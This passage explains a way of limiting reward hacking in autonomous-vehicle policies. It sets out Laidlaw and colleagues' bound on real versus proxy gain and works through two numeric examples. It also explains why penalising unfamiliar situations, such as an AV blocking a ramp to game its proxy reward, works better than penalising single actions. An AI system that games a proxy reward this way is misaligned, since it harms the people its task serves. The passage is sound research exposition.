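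The correlation holds only in situations that human drivers produce, and a blocked ramp is not one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for moving too far from human driving. The reasoning behind the penalty can be written as

real gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the real reward under human driving, and χ² measures how much the policy's mix of situations and actions differs from that of human drivers. Both gains are relative to human driving and in standard deviations.

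Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy improves the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1, the real goal must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 9, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.8)/0.8 = −1, so the real result could be much worse than human driving. A policy that improves the proxy less can therefore be safer if it stays close to familiar traffic.

The penalty covers situations as well as actions, which matters because each of the blocking AV's actions is unremarkable on its own. Human drivers also brake and stand still, but they almost never wait on a ramp for minutes when the road ahead is free. A penalty that only compared actions one at a time could miss this difference. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, which included the traffic simulator, penalising differences in situations prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions.

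Human driving causes traffic waves, and an AV prevents them by keeping gaps that human drivers would close. A strong penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would discourage these useful gaps as well as blocking the ramp, while a weak one might permit both. The designer still has to decide how much unfamiliar behaviour to allow, and needs some measure of the real goal to check that choice.
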